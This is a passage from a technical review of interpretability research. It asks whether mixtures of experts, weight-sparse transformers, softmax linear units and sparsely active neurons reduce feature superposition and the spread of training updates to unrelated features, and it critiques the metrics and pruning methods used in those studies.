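Features within a block can still overlap. Eight features do not fit at right angles into six dimensions, and in this model some remained in superposition in one of the experts. If that expert held four features and the others held two each, the four could form two opposite pairs, with half a dimension per feature, while the other four features would each have a full dimension. A training step would then cause the same interference among the four paired features as in a dense layer with two dimensions.

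A dense model could also reach this arrangement, with four features on their own axes and two opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues found that features in dense toy models tend to form small groups at right angles to one another, with no interference between groups. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar block structure in another dense toy model, with block sizes that depended on the architecture. So the blocks alone don't distinguish experts from a dense layer, and some of the reduction in overlap probably comes from storing eight features instead of ten.

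Separate experts can also lose features that occur together. If 20 features each appear independently in 10% of inputs, about 61% of inputs contain at least two. When two features are stored in different experts, the router can run only one of them, so the network loses the other feature. In a dense layer, the two features might interfere, but both would still affect the output.

### More experts, fewer features per dimension

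In a larger comparison, Chaudhari and colleagues used 100 equally important features and 20 hidden dimensions in total. They counted stored features per dimension, with values above 1 indicating superposition. For a dense model this is the sum of the squared lengths of all the feature directions, written $\lVert W \rVert_F^2$, divided by $m$. For an MoE they used

$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e \frac{\lVert W^e \rVert_F^2}{m}$$

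where $p_e$ is the average rescaled router weight of expert $e$. The dense model had the most features per dimension, and the number fell as the experts multiplied from 4 to 10 to 20. The dense model also reconstructed its inputs somewhat better.

The trend is less convincing than it looks, because the number of active experts changed too. The rescaled router weights add up to 1 on every input, so the sum is already an average over experts, and the formula then divides it by $k$ again. The last column below shows the score each model would get if every dimension in it held exactly two features:

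| Model | Dimensions per expert | Active experts, $k$ | Score at two features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| dense | 20 | – | 2.0 |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 0.4 |

The score would fall as the number of experts grew, even if the packing stayed the same. If $p_e$ were instead the probability that the router selects an expert, the values would add up to $k$ and the division would be correct. Chaudhari and colleagues call $p_e$ a probability but define it as the average router weight. This doesn't affect the comparison between the dense model and the four-expert model, because $k$ is 1, and that comparison favors the experts.

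### Softer boundaries

Chaudhari and colleagues then repeated the phase-change experiments with two or three features and one or two dimensions per expert. They varied how rare the features were and how important the last one was. Dense models had clear boundaries between ignoring the last feature, isolating it and overlapping it with other features. In models with several experts, the boundaries mostly faded, and one expert tended to store the last feature more cleanly than the others.

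Here Chaudhari and colleagues matched active parameters, so a model with three experts had three times as many feature weights as the dense one. With two features and two one-dimensional experts, there is a dimension for each feature, and they explain that this MoE keeps the last feature because it has the capacity. A larger dense model might keep it too.

Some of the blurring may also be noise. They trained ten models for each setting and kept the best, but they report that MoE training was less stable than dense training. If some settings end in a worse solution by chance, a sharp boundary will look ragged. In any case, the amount of overlap that remains matters more for off-target change than how abruptly packing changes.

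### Which inputs reach which expert

Even a feature that one expert stores cleanly may often be processed elsewhere, since the router responds to the whole input. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 models with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions each, starting from ordinary random weights. They then recorded how often the router used an expert when a feature that the expert stored monosemantically was present. For experts with one such feature:

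| Input | How often the router picked the expert |
|---|---|
| any | 9.6% |
| contains the feature, among others | 17.9% |
| contains only the feature | 67.2% |

When the feature appeared alongside others, the router sent about 82% of inputs to experts other than the one that stores the feature cleanly. Training on such inputs would mostly change those other experts.

The models also stored few features monosemantically. They have 100 hidden dimensions for 100 features, enough for one each, but 461 of the 1,000 experts stored no monosemantic features. The other experts' counts add up to about seven per model. Initializing the router with a set of features assigned to each expert raised this to about ten, and the router then always selected an expert when one of that expert's monosemantic features appeared alone. In a separate experiment with equally important features, the experts stored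 all of them in superposition.

Chaudhari and colleagues also describe an MoE that would have no superposition. If at most $a$ features are present at once, the designer can build one expert for every possible set of $a$ features, with a separate dimension for each feature in the set. With 20 features and at most two present, that takes 190 experts. With 100 features and at most five present, it takes about 75 million.

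Every feature in the 190-expert model would have 19 separate copies, one for each possible partner. Training on a feature in one combination would leave the other 18 copies unchanged. That would prevent off-target change very effectively, but the network would have to learn each feature 19 times.

### Modules from a sparsity penalty

Designers who build experts into a network set the boundaries between them in advance. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) tested whether a penalty on the weights could produce separate parts without predefined boundaries. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons on pairs of seven-bit numbers, $a$ and $b$. It learned five rules at once: $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$. The rules shared all the hidden layers, but each had its own seven outputs.

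The penalty was $L_1$, which adds $l$ times the average absolute value of the weights to the loss, where $l$ is the penalty's strength. It pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight is, so weights that contribute little end up at or near zero.

To see what each weight did, they set it to zero and measured how much each rule's outputs changed, or estimated that change from gradients. They kept the top quarter of weights for each rule in each layer and computed how the effect of each weight was divided among the rules. If $s_1, \dots, s_5$ are the shares, its concentration is

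$$z = \frac{s_1^2 + \dots + s_5^2 - \tfrac15}{1 - \tfrac15}$$

A weight that serves one rule scores $z = 1$, one that serves all five equally scores 0, and one that serves two equally scores 0.375. The modularity score $M$ of a layer is the average of $z$ over these weights, with more influential weights counting more.

Without the penalty, the median $M$ in the deepest hidden layer was 0.277 over 30 training runs. It rose to 0.481 at $l=1$ and 0.883 at $l=5$, then leveled off. The first layer remained mostly shared. An $L_2$ penalty, which shrinks weights but rarely to zero, separated the deeper layers much less.

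The researchers also kept only the weights selected for one rule and set the rest to zero. The reduced network still performed well on that rule but did worse on the other four. The same test gave similar results on logical rules, on pairs of handwritten digits and in a very small transformer, although the size of the drop on the other rules varied.

This is good evidence that a sparsity penalty can reduce weight sharing between tasks, at least near the output. The separate outputs probably help a great deal, since a neuron in the last hidden layer can serve one rule by losing its connections to the other rules' outputs, whereas a language model uses the same outputs for every task.

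Separate modules did not stop training on one rule from affecting the rest. In another experiment, Shi, Ouyang and Qian trained networks at $l=5$ and gave one rule five times its usual weight in the loss. Emphasizing $ab$ or $a(a+b)$ improved all five rules, while emphasizing $a^2$ or $b^2$ improved that rule but made the others worse on average. They trained these networks from scratch and did not repeat the experiment without the penalty, so the experiment can't show whether modularity reduced these effects.

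### From toy models to real ones

The features in the expert experiments occur independently, so any overlap between them is accidental. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a similar narrow network on data showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia. Related words clustered together, especially when the layer was very narrow or when training penalized large weights. This overlap was often helpful. For example, "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together, so the presence of one helped the network reconstruct the other. A low overlap score could therefore mean that an MoE has removed accidental packing, or that it has lost useful relations.

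Routing is also easier in the toy model, because the router reads the original list of features, where each has its own position. A router in a transformer reads the residual stream, where features may already overlap. Each toy expert writes to a separate output for every feature, whereas real experts all write to the same stream. The zeros between blocks therefore apply only inside the experts, and features from different experts can overlap again once the layer adds its output to the stream. The toy model has only one layer, so it has no attention weights or later layers through which training on one feature could affect another.

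Chaudhari and colleagues use "more monosemantic" to mean less superposition. Their measures depend only on the lengths of feature directions and the angles between them, so they provide little evidence about whether individual neurons in an expert have a single meaning. Herbst, Wermter and Lee tested neurons in real models directly in *The Expert Strikes Back* and found those in experts less polysemantic than those in dense layers. However, *RouterInterp* presents evidence that a whole expert typically covers many unrelated fine-grained features.

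## Language models trained with mostly zero weights

Language models form their own features from text, so they have to be used to test whether training with mostly zero weights moves unrelated features onto different connections. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI provide the most detailed evidence. They trained transformers with as few as one weight in a thousand nonzero on Python code.

### Training under a limit

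The models have the same general design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Most have eight layers and a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide. In each training step, the AdamW optimizer first updates the weights as it would in a dense network. The training program then keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. Each matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries. This limit also applies to the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the start of the network.

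If a matrix may keep two of its four weights and an update leaves them at 0.78, −0.52, 0.13 and 0.04, the step ends by setting the two closest to zero to 0, which leaves 0.78, −0.52, 0 and 0. The optimizer still computes gradients for the two zeros, so either can return if a later update moves it further from zero than one of the kept weights. The pattern of connections can therefore change during training, unlike the fixed masks in the earlier algebra.

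Training starts with a dense network, and the permitted number of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of the run, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. Gao and colleagues raise the learning rate as the network gets sparser. They also leave each neuron at least four nonzero weights so that fewer neurons die (stop responding to any input), though many still do.

The models also have mild activation sparsity. At several points in each layer, they keep the largest quarter of the activations and set the others to zero. Some activation sparsity improved the results, but too much made them worse.

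These networks have unusually little need for feature sharing. Widening a network normally adds weights, but the researchers can widen these networks while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, which spreads the same number of connections over more neurons. The vocabulary is also small, with 2,048 tokens for a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, whereas a general-purpose model's vocabulary is many times larger than the width of its stream. A separate dense table stores the frequencies of token pairs, so the sparse weights don't have to. If features overlap less in these models, the extra room may be part of the reason.

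There is some evidence that features share positions less as weights become sparser. Values in the residual stream are rarely exactly zero, so Gao and colleagues measured their kurtosis, which is high when a value usually stays near its average and occasionally moves far from it. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and a position that is 1 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of about 98. Kurtosis rose with weight sparsity, although the training method doesn't directly require this. One would expect this rise if features were coming to use individual positions, but high kurtosis, like activation sparsity, doesn't rule out sharing between rare features.

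### Finding the circuit for one task

To see how the models work, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple Python tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one, it closes a string with a single or double quote. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still perform it.

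They divide the network into nodes. A node is a neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or a single position that a layer reads from or writes to in the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight connecting two nodes. The search, called pruning, works as follows:

1. It attaches an on/off switch to every node.
2. A node that is switched off stays at its average activation over the training data. This is called mean ablation. The node no longer responds to the input, but later nodes still receive a typical value from it.
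3. An optimizer adjusts the switches and leaves the model's weights alone. It minimizes the error on the task plus a penalty for every node that is still on. A switch jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful gradient, so the optimizer uses the slope of a smooth curve instead.
4. The search ends with the smallest set of nodes that reaches a chosen loss, usually 0.15. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 86% would have this loss.

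On average over the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted Python equally well. In the reverse test, ablating only the circuit made performance on the task collapse, so the nodes in the circuit matter to the full model.

Some of the 16-fold difference may follow directly from the zeros, because the main measure of size is the number of edges. Ten neurons that each read 40 positions have 400 edges in a dense network but about four if one weight in a hundred is nonzero. Counting nodes would avoid this problem.

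Making the weights sparser at a fixed width gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both. It isn't clear how far this can go. Barez and colleagues report that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult, and sparse training already takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as training a dense model of similar ability.

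### Connections beyond the task

The circuit for closing quotes is the clearest. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is positive on both single and double opening quotes, and another is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it raises the probability of the matching closing quote. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

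Its main components are the two neurons and two attention channels. They have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, and the quote circuit uses 9 of these. The remaining 32 either serve something else or have little effect. Gao and colleagues published similar counts for two other tasks:

| Task | Components | Edges to the rest of the network | Edges per component |
|---|---|---|---|
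| closing a quote | 4 | 41 | 10 |
| tracking a variable's type | 7 | 100 | 14 |
| counting nested brackets | 6 | 283 | 47 |

The bracket circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal that is active on every opening bracket over the preceding text. From this, the researchers correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to make errors. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. The researchers' count for this circuit leaves out another 59 attention channels and neurons, with 1,217 additional edges. They also chose the three tasks because the circuits looked simple, so components elsewhere in the models may well have more connections.

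A circuit can share features with the rest of the model through any edge that leads out of it. Suppose training on quotes changes the weights into the neuron that detects them. The neuron's activation then changes, and every outgoing edge passes the change on. In a dense model those edges lead to all 2,048 positions in the residual stream, while in a sparse one they lead to a handful, so the change directly affects fewer of them. The number of edges doesn't show what the ones leading out of the circuit are for, though. Other parts of the model may also use the information that a string is open, for example to avoid treating its contents as code. A developer would probably want to keep such useful sharing.

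Gao and colleagues also checked whether nodes kept the same meaning across all the pretraining data, and found that some were exactly monosemantic and others were not. Their example, which they call cherry-picked, is a node that is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere. As in the toy models, two features that never occur together share one dimension in opposite directions, which gives an off-target ratio of about −1. The coupling helps here because a training step that makes the model close double-quoted strings more reliably should do the same for single-quoted ones.

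Gao and colleagues write that in more complex tasks, concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also perform other tasks, though much less than in dense models. They suggest that a little superposition may be useful to the networks, or that they would have to be far wider to eliminate it. This is their most direct statement about feature sharing, but they don't quantify it. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) adds that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

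### Overlap between tasks

Small circuits can still share a large fraction of their nodes. Suppose two tasks each use 160 nodes in a dense model and share 80 of them, while in a sparse model they each use 10 and share 5. The sparse circuits are 16 times smaller, but in both models each task shares half of its nodes with the other. The Jaccard index, a standard measure of overlap that divides the number of shared nodes by the number that appear in either circuit, is one third in both models.

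Smaller circuits are less likely to share nodes by chance. If each circuit's nodes were selected at random from 10,000, two circuits of 160 nodes would share 2.6 on average, and two circuits of 10 nodes would share 0.01. Real circuits aren't random selections, however, because some tasks are related. Two of the 20 Python tasks are versions of the same variable-type problem, and several others depend on recognizing the same keywords.

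Gao and colleagues did not report how much the circuits for different tasks overlap. They released the models and the pruned circuits, so other researchers could calculate this.

The result would need a dense baseline. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks in ordinary language models, and its findings suggest that this baseline may already be low. Circuits built from large components overlapped heavily, with a Jaccard index between 0.62 and 1.00 for Gemma-2 models under one method of choosing components. Circuits built from individual neurons barely overlapped, with an index of at most 0.19, except for two closely related question sets, where it was between 0.35 and 0.56.

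Dense models could still have substantial interference, because a circuit includes only the neurons that matter most for a task, while a training step changes every weight that has a gradient. Many small overlaps outside the circuits could add up, as Hu and colleagues argued for knowledge editing.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing dense and weight-sparse models. Sheng and Fu trained eight-layer transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They used the same method of keeping the largest weights, but set only 25% to 90% of the weights to zero. Some tasks need a single logical rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q separately, and others combine rules.

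For each combined task, Sheng and Fu kept only the circuits of certain single-rule tasks, ablated everything else and counted how many of the correct predictions survived:

| Nodes kept | Dense model | Model with 75% zeros |
|---|---|---|
| circuits of the rules that the task needs | 93% | 92% |
| circuits of other rules | 77% | 72% |
| random nodes, equally many | 30% | 33% |

In both models, circuits for the wrong rules preserved most of the predictions, so the circuits evidently overlap a lot. The sparse model's circuits were slightly more specific. Two other extraction methods gave differences in the same direction, from 72% to 68% and from 89% to 83%. Sheng and Fu think that part of the shared circuitry handles the format used in all the proofs.

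These differences are small, and the models are only mildly sparse. A neuron with 2,048 inputs still has about 500 connections when three quarters of its weights are zero, compared with the few dozen that OpenAI describes for its models. So the experiment is weak evidence that weight sparsity reduces sharing, and it can't show how much overlap remains when only one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

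A second experiment found no clear advantage for sparsity. Sheng and Fu ablated the nodes that were in the circuit for a combined task but not in the circuits for the single-rule tasks. Accuracy on the single-rule tasks stayed at 97.5% or higher in both dense and sparse models. This was an easy test to pass, since the ablated nodes were by definition outside the circuits for those tasks.

Their work also shows how much a measure of overlap can depend on minor choices. They compared the ten most connected attention heads in a dense model with the ten in a sparse model and got a Jaccard index of 0.67. However, many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties by taking heads in numerical order. With random tie-breaking, the index fell to 0.03.

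### Circuits that the model may not use

Circuit sizes and overlaps are informative only if the pruned circuit does what the full model does. In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program tested whether it does by repeating the work on simple English stories. The new models had three tasks: matching "he" or "she" to a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two people, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark.

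The main result held on both pronoun tasks, where sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the question task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. This comparison counted nodes rather than edges, so the zero weights alone can't explain the smaller circuits.

The researcher then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task that the model had no reason to have learned, which was to predict "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after a clause about a woman. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. This was larger than the circuit for the real pronoun task, which took about 10 nodes. But if pruning can find a compact circuit for a behaviour that the model doesn't have, finding one for a real behaviour is weaker evidence of how the model produces it.

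Some circuits also left out steps that the full model relies on. After pruning, the attention head in one pronoun circuit attended equally to every earlier token, though in the original model it focused strongly on the name. This simpler method still worked because the circuit's remaining nodes responded only to names, so the head's attention to other tokens didn't matter.

Individual nodes also played different roles in the pruned and original models. One was negative on female names in the pruned model and positive on male names in the original. Another distinguished questions from statements after pruning, but its activation in the original model didn't predict whether a sentence was a question. A node might therefore look monosemantic in a circuit only because pruning has removed its other inputs.

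The fourth objection concerns generalization. In the two-person task, the correct pronoun refers to the first name. The researcher pruned only on prompts with one man and one woman, where a circuit can find the correct pronoun by using the first name's gender or the opposite of the second name's gender. The second rule always fails when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 89% of mixed-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it must mostly have used the first rule.

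The researcher ran pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts. These circuits reproduced the model's answers on the pruning data with a rule the model wasn't using.

Such circuits are possible because a search that can ablate thousands of nodes can find a set whose effects cancel in just the right way. Pruning also shrinks the activations in the residual stream, and the last normalization step then scales up whatever remains, so a few nodes can have an effect that would take many nodes in the full model. When the researcher held this scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. They generalized better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one.

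Unlike the original method, the replication set ablated nodes to zero instead of to their averages, because this usually gave smaller circuits. The researcher later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful, although it gave circuits of about 100 nodes for simple pronoun matching. The objections may therefore apply less strongly to the Python circuits. Gao and colleagues described mean ablation as an imperfect test. A stricter test would replace each supposedly irrelevant node with its values on random training text, but in their early experiments this was much harder for circuits to pass. Their reverse test can show that a circuit's nodes are important, but not that the other nodes are unimportant.

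The researcher stressed that the results show a flaw in the pruning algorithm and are only weak evidence about whether sparse training is promising. Sparse training could separate features well even if pruning describes them badly. But if pruning misses nodes that the model uses, the true circuits are larger than the published ones and may overlap more. Someone would have to repeat the comparison with a better pruning method to find out whether the 16-fold advantage holds.

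### Single weights over all the data

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a 2026 conference paper, studies individual weights without using tasks or pruning. The researchers delete one weight at a time and look for the inputs on which it matters, using text that resembles the model's full training data. A weight that matters only in one recognizable situation is less likely to serve many unrelated features.

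For each weight, the procedure is:

1. Set the weight to zero, run the model on a large sample of text and record where its predictions change most.
2. Show these places to a language model, which proposes up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters. Each rule is a small Python function that can examine the current token and up to eight tokens on either side. One rule, for example, is true when the token is "import" or "from".
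3. Restore the weight only where the rule is true, and measure how much of the damage this repairs. Then restore it only where the rule is false.
4. Check the best rule on text that the language model has not seen.

If $L_{\text{intact}}$ is the loss of the original model, $L_{\text{deleted}}$ the loss without the weight and $L_{\text{rule}}$ the loss when the weight is present only where the rule is true, the recovered share is

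$$r = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

The same formula gives $v$, the share recovered where the rule is false. The score is the smaller of $r$ and $1 - v$. The researchers call a weight interpretable if the score is at least 0.75 and the rule is true on no more than half of the text. Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If restoring it where the rule is true removes 0.00036 of that increase, and restoring it elsewhere removes 0.00004, then $r$ is 0.9, $v$ is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. A rule that was true on a random half of the text would score about 0.5.

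The test covered four models: the sparse Python model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from the replication on English stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. In the sparse models, 17% to 35% of the nonzero weights were interpretable, compared with 5% to 9% in the dense models.

A later version of the work scored each weight on ten separate samples of text and required the result to be reliably better than chance. In the sparse models, 12% to 31% of the weights still passed, but almost none did in the dense models. Lasting differences between weights accounted for 85% to 90% of the variation in scores in the sparse models and 47% in Pythia, where much of the rest came from differences between the text samples. Changing the language model that writes the rules moved the percentages by as much as 30 points, but they were always higher for the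 sparse models.

This test relates more closely to the gradient argument than circuit size does. Deleting a weight changes what its neuron receives on an input $B$ by the size of the weight times $B_k$, the value at the position that the weight reads. A training step changes it by the size of the step times the same $B_k$. Deleting a weight therefore matters on roughly the same inputs as training it would. If a weight matters only on "import" and "from", changing it slightly should not affect the model's output on most other text.

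The researchers also found structure inside single neurons. A neuron in the Python model is active mainly on numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, each with its own rule. Some matter for one-digit numbers, others for two or three digits. In the English model, a neuron that seems to detect speech verbs has 86 nonzero input weights. Among the 20 with the strongest effects, six raise the activation on words such as "said" and "whispered", three lower it on words such as "thought" and "believed", and one lowers it on "would" and "could". The rest respond mainly to punctuation. Not all of these rules passed the threshold, but the pattern suggests that two inputs can use the same neuron and still update mostly different weights leading into it, a separation that counting neurons would not reveal.

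A weight that follows a simple rule can still serve several purposes. For example, a weight that matters only on commas may affect lists, dates and clauses, and training it for one of these would change the others. The test shows where a weight matters but not what it does there. It also changes one weight at a time, while fine-tuning changes many at once and can make zero weights nonzero again if it allows new connections.

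Effect size also complicates the comparison with dense models. A dense network spreads its computation over many more weights, so deleting any one of them usually has a tiny effect, and the researchers found that rules for weights with tiny effects are less reliable. The rules for some dense weights may fail because the effects are too small to describe, not because the weights serve several features. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since the rules for the few dense weights with large effects also held up less well on new text.

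Even in the sparse models, no short rule passes the test for most nonzero weights. Some of these weights may need a richer rule. One weight in the quote-closing circuit scored −0.98 with a rule that used only the current token, because a quote mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when the rule could also use the preceding eight tokens. Other weights may serve several unrelated features, but the test doesn't distinguish these two groups because both fail.

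## Networks with few active neurons, and networks pruned after training

Networks with few active neurons could limit off-target change if different inputs activate different neurons. Researchers have mostly built these networks to make neurons easier to interpret, so their experiments measure what neurons respond to rather than how far the effects of training spread.

### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual nonlinear function in the feed-forward layers with one that makes neurons compete:

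$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \times \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Strong neurons suppress weak ones, so inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1) become about (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature that uses one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), barely changes, while a feature spread evenly over four, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its strength. Training should therefore tend to give each feature its own neuron.

The researchers rated neurons without knowing which model they came from. They spent a minute or two on the passages that activated each neuron most strongly, and called the neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of those activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of neurons were interpretable, compared with 35% in ordinary models. With 64 layers, the shares were 42% and 33%.

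On its own, the new function made models perform only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, which subtracts a vector's average and rescales the result to a standard size. But rescaling can bring back features that the function has suppressed. Suppose one feature, active alone, puts a strength of 4 on one of four neurons, and another, active alone, puts a strength of 1 on each of two. The function changes these strengths to 3.8 and 0.37, a ratio of about ten to one. The LayerNorm then changes them to 1.7 and 1.

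The ratings used activations from before the LayerNorm, but the next weights in the network act on the activations after the LayerNorm has rescaled them. One researcher informally sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Many more of the neuron's weak activations were unrelated to those words after the LayerNorm than before it. Elhage and colleagues warned that the design might make some features clearer by hiding others. Hidden features still matter for off-target change, because the gradient of each outgoing weight depends on the neuron's rescaled activation.

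They later lost confidence in the rating method too, because a neuron can have one meaning when it is strongly active and several when it is weakly active.

### When only one neuron can be active

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes models trained so that only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. The paper explains why with an example network that has a single on/off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together. Each feature has its own correct next token.

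- If the neuron is active only on A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens on the other inputs. The average loss is $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$.
- If it is active on both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens. The loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron. When a training step changes the neuron's output weights for A, the output on B changes by the same amount, so the off-target ratio is 1.

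A limit on active neurons is more likely to separate features if the layer also has many neurons. Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes could not make language models fully monosemantic, but their example has only one neuron for four features. With four neurons, and still only one active at a time, each feature could have its own neuron and the loss could fall to zero.

### The Sparse Transformer

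Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, combined a wide layer with a strict limit. Their network computes all the activations in a feed-forward layer, keeps the $K$ largest and sets the rest to zero:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\, \text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\, x))$$

They trained 35 five-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The models combine seven layer widths, from 1 to 64 times the residual stream's 256 dimensions, with $K$ set to 8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit. Wider layers made up for some of the accuracy lost to small values of $K$. In the main model, at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer, or about 0.1%, are active on any token.

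To score a neuron, GPT-4o-mini first described the passages that activated it most strongly. It then used only the description to judge whether the neuron was active on 20 new passages, half of which activated it. Guessing would give a score of 0.5. The researchers averaged the scores of 100 random neurons per model:

| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
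| narrow dense | 256 | none | 0.565 |
| dense, matched for loss | 1,024 | none | 0.605 |
| dense, matched for width | 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
| sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

The width-matched comparison shows that most of the improvement came from limiting the number of active neurons. The layer also sets weak activations to exactly zero, so they can't contain hidden features.

The gap in scores may still overstate the difference in sharing. A neuron that is active on much of the text is hard to describe in a sentence, even if it represents one broad property. The active passages also came disproportionately from strong activations. Features could also be spread across combinations of the eight active neurons, which a test of single neurons would miss.

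### Squeezing sparse neurons into a dense layer

Korznikov and colleagues then used the sparse model to observe feature sharing as it appears. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of one sparse layer of 8,192, a procedure called distillation. The copy was fairly accurate, with a normalized squared error of about 8%.

For each sparse neuron, the researchers averaged the activity of every dense neuron over the inputs on which the sparse neuron was active. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the total. Conversely, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's total. The two counts are consistent, since there are eight sparse neurons for every dense one and $8 \times 20 = 160$.

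One dense neuron made four unrelated kinds of prediction: body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and time expressions after "upon". The mixing was also visible in the weights, where a dense neuron's vectors had a typical cosine of 0.60 with the weighted average of its sparse neurons' vectors, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled baseline.

If a feature uses 20 dense neurons and 150 features use each of those neurons, training on that feature could spread to roughly 3,000 others at most. Two features that share one of 20 equally active neurons have an off-target ratio of 0.05 in the outgoing matrix. In the sparse layer, they would have separate neurons and a ratio of 0. Thousands of small overlaps in the dense layer could add up, as in the knowledge-editing experiments.

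The figure of 150 may be too high, because up to eight sparse neurons are active at once. If one of them accounts for a dense neuron's activity, the calculation also counts the others. An ordinary dense model might also share neurons differently, because this dense layer learned to copy another layer instead of predicting text. Even so, the experiment shows directly that compressing features learned from real language can produce polysemantic neurons.

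### Sparsely active experts

Computing 8,192 activations and discarding nearly all of them is wasteful, and a mixture of experts (MoE) avoids some of this work. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes MoE-X, which makes two changes to a standard MoE to increase activation sparsity.

The experts use ReLU instead of GELU, a smoother function that rarely gives exact zeros. This reduced the average number of nonzero activations from about 4,091 to 166.

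The router also favors the experts expected to have the fewest active neurons. Running every expert to count them would undo the computational savings of routing, so the router estimates the count from the mean and spread of each expert's weights. If these give a neuron's input an estimated mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability that the neuron is active is $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

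Yang and colleagues tested the design on written records of chess games, where the true position of the pieces is known. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron detects each board property, averaged over all properties, while reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the board. All models had the same number of active parameters, and the expert-based ones ran two of eight experts.

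| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| dense, GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| dense, ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| dense, softmax linear units | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| standard MoE | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE with the new router only | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| MoE with ReLU experts only | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (both changes) | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Nearly all of the improvement over a standard MoE came from ReLU rather than the new router. But ReLU lowered both scores in the dense model, so sparse activity seems to have helped only when the layer was also wide. The poor scores for softmax linear units fit the later doubts about them.

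The comparison also favors the experts because coverage counts only the best neuron for each property. The experts have 16,384 neurons in total, four times as many as the dense layer, so a good match is more likely. Unlike the Sparse Transformer study, this table has no dense model of the same total width. More experts did not automatically help, since three designs with many small experts had reconstruction scores between 0.426 and 0.528, below the dense baseline.

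Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, shrinks each expert to a single neuron. In the largest models, less than 0.1% of the feed-forward parameters are active for each token. In a small model trained on TinyStories, Schug compared tokens by the cosine between their router weights. Characters' names tended to use similar sets of neurons, and the closest matches for "dog" included other animals. Separate experts scale the off-target ratio by a factor close to this cosine, so training on one name should affect other names more than it affects unrelated words, which is often what a developer would want.

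### Pruning a trained network

A less compute-intensive way to get a sparse network is to train a dense one and then delete most of its weights. This is also called pruning, but unlike the pruning used to find circuits, it changes the model permanently.

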